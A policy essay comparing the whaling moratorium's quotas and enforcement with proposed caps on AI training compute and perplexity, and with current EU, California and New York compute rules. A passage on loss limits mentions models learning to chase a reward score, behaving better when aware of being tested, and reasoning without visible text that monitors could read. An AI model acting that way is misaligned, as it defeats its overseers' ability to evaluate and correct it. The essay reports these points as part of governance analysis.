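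In Japan and Norway, however, American pressure fits the timing of the halt much better than scarcity does. Scarcity does not explain why they stopped, because both were mainly hunting minke whales, which were still numerous, and both later resumed hunting them.

Two US laws made that pressure effective. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 allowed the president to ban fish imports from a country whose citizens undermined a conservation agreement. The Packwood–Magnuson Amendment of 1979 required the government to cut such a country's fishing allocation in US waters by at least half. Japan's fish catch off Alaska was worth far more than its whaling. In November 1984 Japan agreed to give up commercial whaling by 1988 in return for a US promise not to apply the laws. Conservation groups sued to force the government to impose sanctions anyway, but the US Supreme Court ruled against them five to four in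 June 1986. Japan then withdrew its objection in stages.

The United States also formally found in 1986 that Norway's whaling undermined the IWC, which allowed the president to ban imports of Norwegian fish. Norway soon announced that it would suspend the commercial hunt after the 1987 season. When Norway resumed in 1993, the United States made the same finding, but President Clinton chose not to impose sanctions, and Norway kept whaling. The two episodes suggest that the threat worked only while Norway took it seriously, although Norway also had new estimates of the minke stock by 1993, which may also have influenced its decision.

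American leverage over Japan disappeared even faster. During the 1980s the United States gave its own fishing fleet the catch it had previously allocated to foreigners. By the time President Reagan withdrew Japan's fishing rights in 1988 because of its research whaling, Japan had almost none left. The United States had also threatened an import ban, but it has never imposed one over whaling.

Public opinion affected whaling mainly through governments. Campaigns to save the whales helped produce the American laws and gave governments without whaling fleets a reason to join the IWC and vote. They did not persuade Norway or Japan to accept the case against whaling, and falling demand for whale meat has probably had more effect in those countries. Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s but a few thousand tonnes a year recently.

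A zero limit may also be easier to police than a quota. An inspector enforcing a quota needs to know how many whales every ship has killed. If all whaling is illegal, one carcass on deck is enough to prove a violation, and a factory ship fitted out for the Antarctic is suspicious before it catches anything. The low catches after 1988 are consistent with this, but sanctions could also explain them.

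Soviet fleets killed thousands of right whales even though the limit for them was already zero. The ships were at sea legally to hunt other whales, and their crews could hide the protected ones among the permitted catch. A zero limit therefore seems to help most when it applies to the whole activity, because there is then no legal hunt in which to hide illegal catches.

South Korea has banned commercial whaling since 1986, but fishermen there can sell whales that drown in their nets. The IWC's figures for 2000 to 2022 list 171 whales that Koreans killed illegally. The legal trade in drowned whales lets poachers sell their catch and claim that it drowned. A compute cap that banned large training runs but allowed smaller ones in the same data centres would create the same difficulty.

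### Have the whales recovered?

Some whale stocks have recovered. The first estimate for the fin whale across the whole North Pacific suggests that the species has recovered since 1976, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research's *Fin Whale Abundance Estimation in the North Pacific* (2025). The institute ran Japan's research whaling and has an interest in finding plenty of whales, but other scientists have also reported strong growth in several stocks. The humpbacks that migrate along eastern Australia, which the Soviet fleets had nearly wiped out, were increasing by about 11 percent a year in the early 2000s. The institute suggests that Antarctic humpbacks may grow beyond their numbers before commercial whaling.

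Antarctic blue whales are recovering from a much lower point. Scientists estimated that about 2,300 were alive in 1998, around 1 percent of the original population. Their numbers were growing, but even at 7 percent a year a population takes a decade to double.

The recovery of some whale stocks only partly supports the claim that the moratorium succeeded, although the campaign group OceanCare treats it as proof in *IWC70*. The Commission had banned the hunting of blue and humpback whales in the 1960s and of North Pacific fin whales in 1976, so these species were already protected when the moratorium began. Their recovery is good evidence that whales increase when hunting stops, but it is mostly due to the earlier bans and the end of Soviet cheating.

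The moratorium gave the most immediate relief to minke whales, which whaling had harmed least. The IWC's scientists estimated the Antarctic minke population at about 720,000 from surveys between 1985 and 1991, and 515,000 from the surveys that followed. They could not tell whether the population had fallen or more whales had been hidden in the sea ice. Either way, the surveys do not show that minke whales recovered under the moratorium. Its larger benefit was probably to keep fleets from returning to fin, humpback and other stocks as they recovered, but nobody can measure how many whales this saved.

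### A cautious formula

During the moratorium, the Scientific Committee designed a cautious method for setting catch limits, called the Revised Management Procedure (RMP). It uses records of past catches and regular estimates of the number of living whales, which scientists make by counting whales from survey ships. It does not need to know how long whalers took to find a whale or how old the animals were, the kind of information that had caused much argument in the 1950s.

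For one set of assumptions about a stock, the yearly catch limit is

L = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P.

P is the number of whales alive, D is that number as a share of the population before whaling, and μ is a measure of how fast the stock can grow. If D is below 0.54, the limit is zero. For an invented stock of 20,000 whales at 80 percent of its original size, with μ at 0.02, the limit would be

3 × 0.02 × (0.80 − 0.54) × 20,000 = 312 whales.

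If the same 20,000 whales were only 60 percent of the original population, the limit would be 72.

Nobody knows D or μ exactly, so a computer calculates the limit for a wide range of possible values. It gives more weight to values that fit the data, then selects a limit a little below the middle of the weighted results. Poor surveys tend to produce lower limits. If about eight years pass without a new survey, the limit starts shrinking towards zero.

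The committee tested the method by simulating a century of whaling on imaginary stocks. Some simulations assumed that past whalers had killed twice as many whales as the records showed, a sensible precaution because the Soviet fleets had underreported their catches. The RMP cannot stop whalers from exceeding a limit, but it depends much less on whalers' honesty than the old quotas did because it uses counts of living whales.

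The Commission declined to adopt the RMP in 1993. Philip Hammond, the chairman of the Scientific Committee, resigned in protest that members had treated its unanimous advice with contempt. He objected that the Commission would not allow even the amount of whaling its scientists considered safe, whereas Johan Ruud had left the same post in the 1960s because limits were too high. The Commission accepted the RMP a year later but has never used it to set a commercial limit, because members have not agreed on inspection and many oppose whaling on principle.

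Whaling countries use the method themselves. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan describes its limits as "highly precautionary", and they are small compared with its population estimates:

| Species, western North Pacific | Yearly limit | Estimated population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minke | 167 | 20,961 | 0.80% |
| Bryde's | 154 | 16,518 | 0.93% |
| Fin | 60 | 19,299 | 0.31% |
| Sei | 56 | 15,455 | 0.36% |

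Japan appoints the panels that review these calculations, which makes the review less independent than one by the IWC. The panels' reports appear in the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs*. A government can also change the method's target. The version the IWC accepted aims to leave a slow-growing stock at 72 percent of its original size after a century. Norway lowered the target to 60 percent, which permits larger catches. In 2024 the IWC voted 37 to 12 for a resolution criticising the whaling countries' limits as "less conservative" than the accepted ones, according to EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

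### Whaling in 2026

*Hvorfor fortsetter Norge å fange hval?* (Kehayova, 2026) reports that only Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt whales commercially. Norway allowed its whalers to kill 1,641 minke whales in 2026, but they took 418, according to the conservation charity Marine Connection. They had taken 428 the year before. The EIA attributes the unused quota to a lack of economic reason to catch the whales. Norway's limit now restrains the hunt about as little as the Antarctic limits did when the fleets could not find enough whales to fill them, though the cause today is a lack of customers.

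Japan took 60 fin, 143 Bryde's and 35 sei whales in 2025, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan, as well as minke whales near the coast. It had added fin whales to the hunt in 2024. Icelandic whalers killed more than 90 whales in 2026, according to *More pregnant whales killed by Norway as latest hunt season ends* (Groves, 2026). That season may have been their last, because Iceland's government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling, according to *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (AsiaOne, 2026).

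The IWC's meeting in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026 left the moratorium in place. Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries had proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Elizabeth Claire Alberts reports in the environmental news site Mongabay that Grenada withdrew the resolution on the last day, although it had not sponsored it. OceanCare reports that Antigua and Barbuda also tried and failed to block the Commission's budget.

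Opponents of whaling lost votes too. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reports that a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic again fell short of the majority it needed. The proposal had failed by one vote in 2024, according to Kämmerer's *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* (2026). Switzerland withdrew a resolution on hunting dolphins and small whales. The members did pass resolutions on stranded whales, ship collisions and the trade in fish swim bladders, which threatens small whales and dolphins because they drown in the fishing nets.

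In a statement to the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission (NAMMCO, 2025), Norway said that the IWC's legitimacy depended on balancing its mandate with its members' diverse interests, and that this did not seem to be happening. The complaint has some basis in the convention, which was written to develop the whaling industry as well as to conserve whales. But Norway has also relaxed its own controls. According to the EIA, it stopped requiring the "blue box" monitoring device on whaling boats in 2023. Crews now report their catches electronically to the Directorate of Fisheries, and *Norway Reopens Annual Whale Hunt Despite Pressure to End Commercial Whaling* reports that most hunts require no independent monitoring on board.

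## What would a compute cap count, and at what level?

Proposals to cap AI training differ by a factor of a thousand in how much compute they would allow for a single run. Those that give a figure count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are fairly easy to define, but the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model every year. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limits based on how well models predict text. Anthropic's chief science officer replied that companies could evade such limits at almost no cost. A shared total, the closest equivalent to a whaling quota, would become outdated just as fast as a cap on single runs, and governments would also have to agree on how to divide it.

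### Proposed limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest detailed plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would not require approval or monitoring.

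Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues set the limit for their ban low because they think setting it too high is much worse than setting it too low. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, so companies that had trained larger models before the ban would keep them, but no newcomer could lawfully train a model on the same scale.

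The plan also limits computing speed. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, meaning chips with the combined power of 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its rated speed, so to reach the ban they would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. They would pass 10²² FLOP in a week, however. The limit on chips therefore makes a banned run very slow to carry out in secret, but does little to stop a medium-sized run that should have had approval.

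The highest ban in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed in 2025. Aguirre's plan and one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would also license developers and require an authority's approval before training. The ban is the last in a series of controls under both plans.

A cap also needs someone with the power to change it. Scher and colleagues would give that power to an Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China, kept small so that it can act quickly. Two governments that agree can move faster than the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which needs a three-fourths majority and lets members object. If the two disagree, the old threshold presumably stays in force, as the old catch limit did in the 1950s.

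### What the count leaves out

The Blue Whale Unit (BWU) measured how much oil a whale would yield, so a fleet that ran out of blue whales could switch to fin whales and stay within the limit. FLOP measures how much arithmetic a developer has done. A developer who reaches a FLOP cap can similarly switch to methods that improve a model without adding much to the count.

Synthetic data, which is training text written by another AI model, is one such method. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word), while generating text takes about two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model with 10¹² parameters writes 10¹³ tokens, and a developer uses them to train a small model with 10¹⁰ parameters:

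Writing the text: 2 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training the small model: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

The training run is within even a 10²⁴ cap, although the developer spent 33 times as much compute preparing for it.

A rule could add the compute used to write the text to the compute used for the run, but this example is also a case of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. If the small model's total also includes the compute that trained the larger one, a single large model could put dozens of small models distilled from it over the cap, and perhaps also any model whose developer collected AI-written pages from the web. If that compute is left out, developers can still easily copy abilities from the big models that already exist while staying under the cap. Developers can also distil models made in other countries. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026),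 in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from.

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers improve it in post-training. They often use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards the good attempts. Much of the compute for RL goes into producing the attempts, and a cap that covered only pretraining would miss all of it. Developers can also continue pretraining an earlier model, so a cap has to count all the compute used to train a model from the start. Otherwise, a developer could divide one large run into several permitted ones.

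Chips can multiply numbers stored in 16 bits or, faster, in 8 bits, and each multiplication counts as one operation either way. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts the usual difference in speed at a factor of two, and at 4.4 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. An inspector who knew exactly which chips had run, and for how long, could still misjudge the total by that factor, and a dishonest developer could understate the total by claiming to have used 16-bit arithmetic.

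Most of these gaps are easier to repair than the BWU's. A treaty can include post-training and data generation in its FLOP count and specify how to count 8-bit operations. It would then depend on much more detailed records from developers, because the compute it counts would no longer be confined to one place or one run.

### A limit that loosens every year

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and no definition of FLOP can solve that problem. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. A newer estimate, by Ho and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is about sixfold. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, the newer estimate comes from tracking how benchmark scores improve, adding data on how much compute went into each model, and estimating how much of the improvement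 came from more compute and how much from better software.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need

10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in two years. The next table continues the calculation for both rates:

| Years from now | FLOP needed, threefold rate | FLOP needed, sixfold rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
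| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

Under a fixed ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, this capability would become legal during the third year at the sixfold rate and during the fifth at the threefold rate. If either rate has held since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, a developer could now build an equally capable model with between 1 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the strictest proposed cap.

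A cap would probably slow progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, but it is unclear by how much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP. The 2025 plan would leave twice that many chips and ten times that many FLOP unmonitored.

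However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable innovations bring different gains at different scales. So a sixfold yearly gain among frontier models doesn't necessarily mean a sixfold gain for models of 10²⁴ FLOP. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

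Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap on compute cannot last unless governments also restrict research into better algorithms. Otherwise the authorities would have to keep lowering the threshold until they were monitoring ordinary home computers, which the plan's designers consider unacceptable. Restricting research would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and it has no real counterpart in whaling. Sonar and better ships helped fleets find whales, but killing 100 whales reduced the stock by the same amount with or without them.

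This drift makes deadlock more dangerous under a compute cap than it was in the IWC. When the whaling countries could not agree, the catch limit stayed the same, though whale stocks kept shrinking. A FLOP threshold that nobody updates becomes three to six times more permissive each year in what it lets developers build.

### What the Claude models used

The drift had been only a forecast until December 2026, when Kaplan put most of that year's Claude models at or below 10²⁶ FLOP. Many had used considerably less, and backslashN notes a later clarification that these figures include post-training. All the frontier models in this group would have been legal under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, with at least a tenfold margin.

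Kaplan goes further, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, developers use most of the compute that matters outside the final training run, where a per-run cap does not apply.

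backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov was less alarmed. "Most" of the models leaves room for the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He also guessed that Anthropic's next large pretraining run would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If so, even the loosest proposed cap would soon begin to bind. Anthropic has postponed that run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

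Nesov's change to his earlier estimate shows how hard it is to judge training FLOP from outside. He had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, the work of about 50,000 H100s. After Anthropic's statement, he guessed 25,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic. The lower chip count would halve the total, and the assumption of 16-bit arithmetic, which H100s do at half the speed, would halve it again, to about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

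### Limiting loss instead

Jakub Pachocki's proposal would solve part of this problem by limiting a result of training instead of its cost. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. To measure it, testers give a model a text and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that came next. For N tokens, the loss is

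L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and the perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower values.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732 in November 2026. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, and then set further limits in the same way. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have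 also called for limits with safeguards before each step.

The main attraction of a loss limit is that it does not loosen when pretraining becomes more efficient. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a sixth of the compute, the developer still has to stop at that loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a personal post on X by Tenobrus, of the model-evaluation organisation METR. Tenobrus thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone for this reason, but is unsure that it is exactly the right measure. Developers can also measure loss before post-training begins, and loss keeps falling after models reach the top score on an ordinary benchmark.

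Comparing loss per token across companies takes some care because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models each have a total loss of 12 on a sentence, but one divides it into 12 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. The second model looks better, although both predict the sentence equally well. Staff at OpenAI replied that this is easy to correct, and it is, for instance by dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead. But somebody has to make the correction, and any choice of text or method will favour some companies over others.

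Kaplan's first objection is more serious. Loss is a measure of pretraining alone, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 gives the figures he used. The capability score in the last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
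| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within one company. A limit at 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

He also argues that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining or training partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that can never write the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors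 would notice that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones, and it may be unclear which changes count as cheating.

The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. As evidence, he published results from automated tests of misaligned behaviour in four models that had similar post-training. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He concedes the evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may just have behaved better under observation.

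OpenAI worries about the opposite risk. As loss falls, its models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Four models from one company are too few to show which danger is greater, and both companies would be bound by the rule they are arguing about.

Loss reflects better algorithms, which a FLOP total misses, and a FLOP total can include reinforcement learning, which loss misses, so a company would find it harder to evade both limits than either one. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Larsen and colleagues would welcome even a simple loss limit, though they prefer other plans. They warn that companies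 would go on discovering better algorithms they couldn't use under the limit, and that capabilities could jump if a company broke the limit or the limit lapsed.

### Dividing a total

A limit on all research compute would avoid having to decide where one training run ends. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that no company use more than 15 percent of its compute to make AI more capable. They count experiments, data generation and filtering, training, and any internal use of AI that supports these. In their example, a company that starts with 64 percent of its compute in this category could shift the excess to serving customers or to safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year, and say that governments should use that year to adopt something stronger.

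Counting all compute used to make AI more capable would cover synthetic data, distillation and post-training under one rule, but auditors would have to decide which work qualifies. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition. The resulting disputes could resemble those over Japan's research whaling.

Some researchers prefer to restrict which models a company may use for research. Under a six-month deployment lag, for example, a company could use only models at least six months old to help build new ones. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a compute cap as about equal to a lag or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more effect in the long run.

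Unlike a whaling quota, a percentage cap grows with the company. A company with a million chips could use 150,000 for this research, and if it bought another million it could use 300,000. Larger companies would keep their advantage, and every company would have a reason to buy more chips.

A true quota would fix one total for everybody. Suppose that governments allow 10²⁷ FLOP of training a year worldwide, and that five developers can each perform 5 × 10²⁶ a year. If anyone may use the total until it runs out, it lasts about 21 weeks and each developer gets 2 × 10²⁶. If one developer then doubles its chips, the total lasts about 17 weeks, and that developer gets 3.3 × 10²⁶ while the others get 1.7 × 10²⁶ each. The others therefore double their chips too, which returns each developer to 2 × 10²⁶ and uses up the total in about 10 weeks. The Antarctic fleets went through the same race with catcher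 boats. The race could be worse with AI, because developers hurrying to train before the total ran out would have less time for safety testing, and any developer that decided to break the rules would have the extra chips to do it.

Fixed national shares would end the race but require a bargain over who gets what. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Shares based on existing chips would give the United States 90 percent of their joint total and China 10 percent, while equal shares would give each 50 percent. China has little reason to accept the first split, or the United States the second. A long negotiation would also reward countries for building data centres before it ended, much as the Soviet Union won 20 percent of the Antarctic catch while it was building new factory ships. If shares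 depended on past use, governments would have a motive to overstate their compute at first, even if they later had a motive to understate it.

Governments could let developers buy and sell their shares as permits. In theory, trading moves compute to whoever can make the best use of it without raising the total. Trading would also favour established companies with large revenues, especially if they received their first permits free based on past use. Newcomers would have to buy from competitors, who might refuse to sell. Permit holders would have a reason to report cheats, because the extra training would make their permits less valuable.

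Those owners would also resist cuts. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a regulator would have to cancel five-sixths of the permits every year to hold capabilities steady. Whaling companies that had paid for ships fought much smaller reductions for two decades.

When Japan bought other countries' whaling fleets and their quotas, the concentration did no extra harm to whales because the total quota stayed the same. Concentrating AI compute permits could be dangerous even under a fixed total. If 20 developers each hold permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, none can use more than that to train a model. If one of them buys all the permits, it can legally use 10²⁷ FLOP to train a single model. A system of tradable permits would therefore also need a cap on each training run.

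## What must developers declare about compute today, and who checks it?

As of December 2026, the European Union and California impose safety duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold, and New York is about to do the same. None of the three has a law in force that caps training compute. In all three places, developers calculate their own compute figures. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand the evidence behind a figure and fine a developer that withholds it, but no authority is known to have checked a developer's figure.

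### Three laws

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who calculates | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Method | Any, with two suggested | Not specified | Not specified |
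| Margin of error | 30 percent | Not specified | Not specified |
| Enforced by | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU's procedure is the most detailed. The European Commission will base its enforcement on its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. In the notice, the developer gives the amount to two significant figures and explains how it was estimated, including any approximations.

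A developer whose estimate is below the threshold sends nothing, though it should keep track of its compute in case later training takes the model over. The European Commission therefore receives figures only from developers who say their models are above the threshold. Developers of smaller general-purpose models must still record their training compute and produce the records on request, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence. So a developer that wrongly places an open model below the threshold also escapes the duty to keep the records that could expose the mistake. Outsiders cannot check the estimate from the model alone, because they can count its parameters but not the tokens used to train it.

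A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models. The developer's duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. Officials consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, among other factors, so a developer has a reason to report a low figure even when it admits to exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative.

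California's SB 53 applies to developers whose models used more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer has to know whether its model passed that threshold, but it need not report the number to the state. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Some earlier proposals would have required outside audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law does not. If a developer concludes that its model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, the state receives no document that anyone could use to check that figure.

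New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

The US executive order of 2023, now revoked, required reports that these laws do not. According to Belfield, companies had to report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs as well as training runs. Developers often rent their chips from another company, so officials could have compared the two companies' reports about the same machines.

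### Research, military and internal use

The EU's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research and AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

Under the guidelines, using a model inside a company counts as putting it on the market only if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a company used only to speed up its own research would therefore seem to fall outside the Act, however much compute went into it. If the company planned to sell the model later, it would have to notify the European Commission in advance, so the duty to notify can depend on the company's plans.

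SB 53 is stricter here, because it applies to a developer that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

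### Working out a figure

The guidelines suggest two methods. For a standard language model, one is the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and training token. By this rule, an invented model with 150 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs

6 × 1.5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is 10 percent below the EU threshold.

The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their rated speed and their utilisation, meaning the share of that speed they actually achieved. Suppose that the developer trained the same model on 4,000 H100s for 66 days, at 40 percent utilisation:

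4,000 × (66 × 86,400) × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At 45 percent utilisation, the result would be about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. An outsider who could count the chips and the days would still have to rely on the developer's figure for utilisation or guess it. The European Commission assumes 50 percent in its worked examples.

The estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's "best judgement". A developer could honestly estimate 9.0 × 10²⁴ for a model that used 1.17 × 10²⁵. This margin is reasonable for a forecast made before training starts, and it does little harm when the threshold only triggers duties. Under a cap, it would in effect let developers exceed the limit by up to 30 percent.

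### What to include

Regulators must also decide which compute counts toward a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes a disagreement over whether to include only pretraining or also post-training and the compute used to answer questions. The EU and California both count post-training, but neither counts the compute used to answer users.

Suppose that the developer of the invented model also spent 4 × 10²³ FLOP on reinforcement learning. Before training, it had a larger model with 500 billion parameters write a trillion tokens of text, and it kept the best tenth. At two operations per parameter and token, writing the text took 10²⁴ FLOP. Failed experiments used another 3 × 10²⁴, and training the larger model had taken 4.5 × 10²⁵. The total depends on where the count stops:

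| Computation added | FLOP added | Running total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 × 10²³ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Writing the text it kept | 1 × 10²³ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Writing the text it threw away | 9 × 10²³ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.34 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Training the larger model | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.84 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

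The EU's count includes only the first four rows. The guidelines count the compute used to generate discarded text, because the developer had to produce all of it to find the best tenth. They exclude safety tests, the training of a model used as a teacher in distillation, and failed experiments whose results the developer throws away. They count every operation equally, whatever precision the chip uses.

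This developer could apparently get back below the threshold, to 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by publishing the text. The guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since nobody can reliably tell such data from the rest of the internet. But competitors could then use the text too, which may be enough to discourage the developer from publishing it.

California's rule counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The rule does not mention generating synthetic data. If every figure in the example were ten times larger, the total would be 1.04 × 10²⁶ under the EU's method and 9.4 × 10²⁵ under a natural reading of California's. The developer would then fall below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ only because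 California counts compute differently from the EU.

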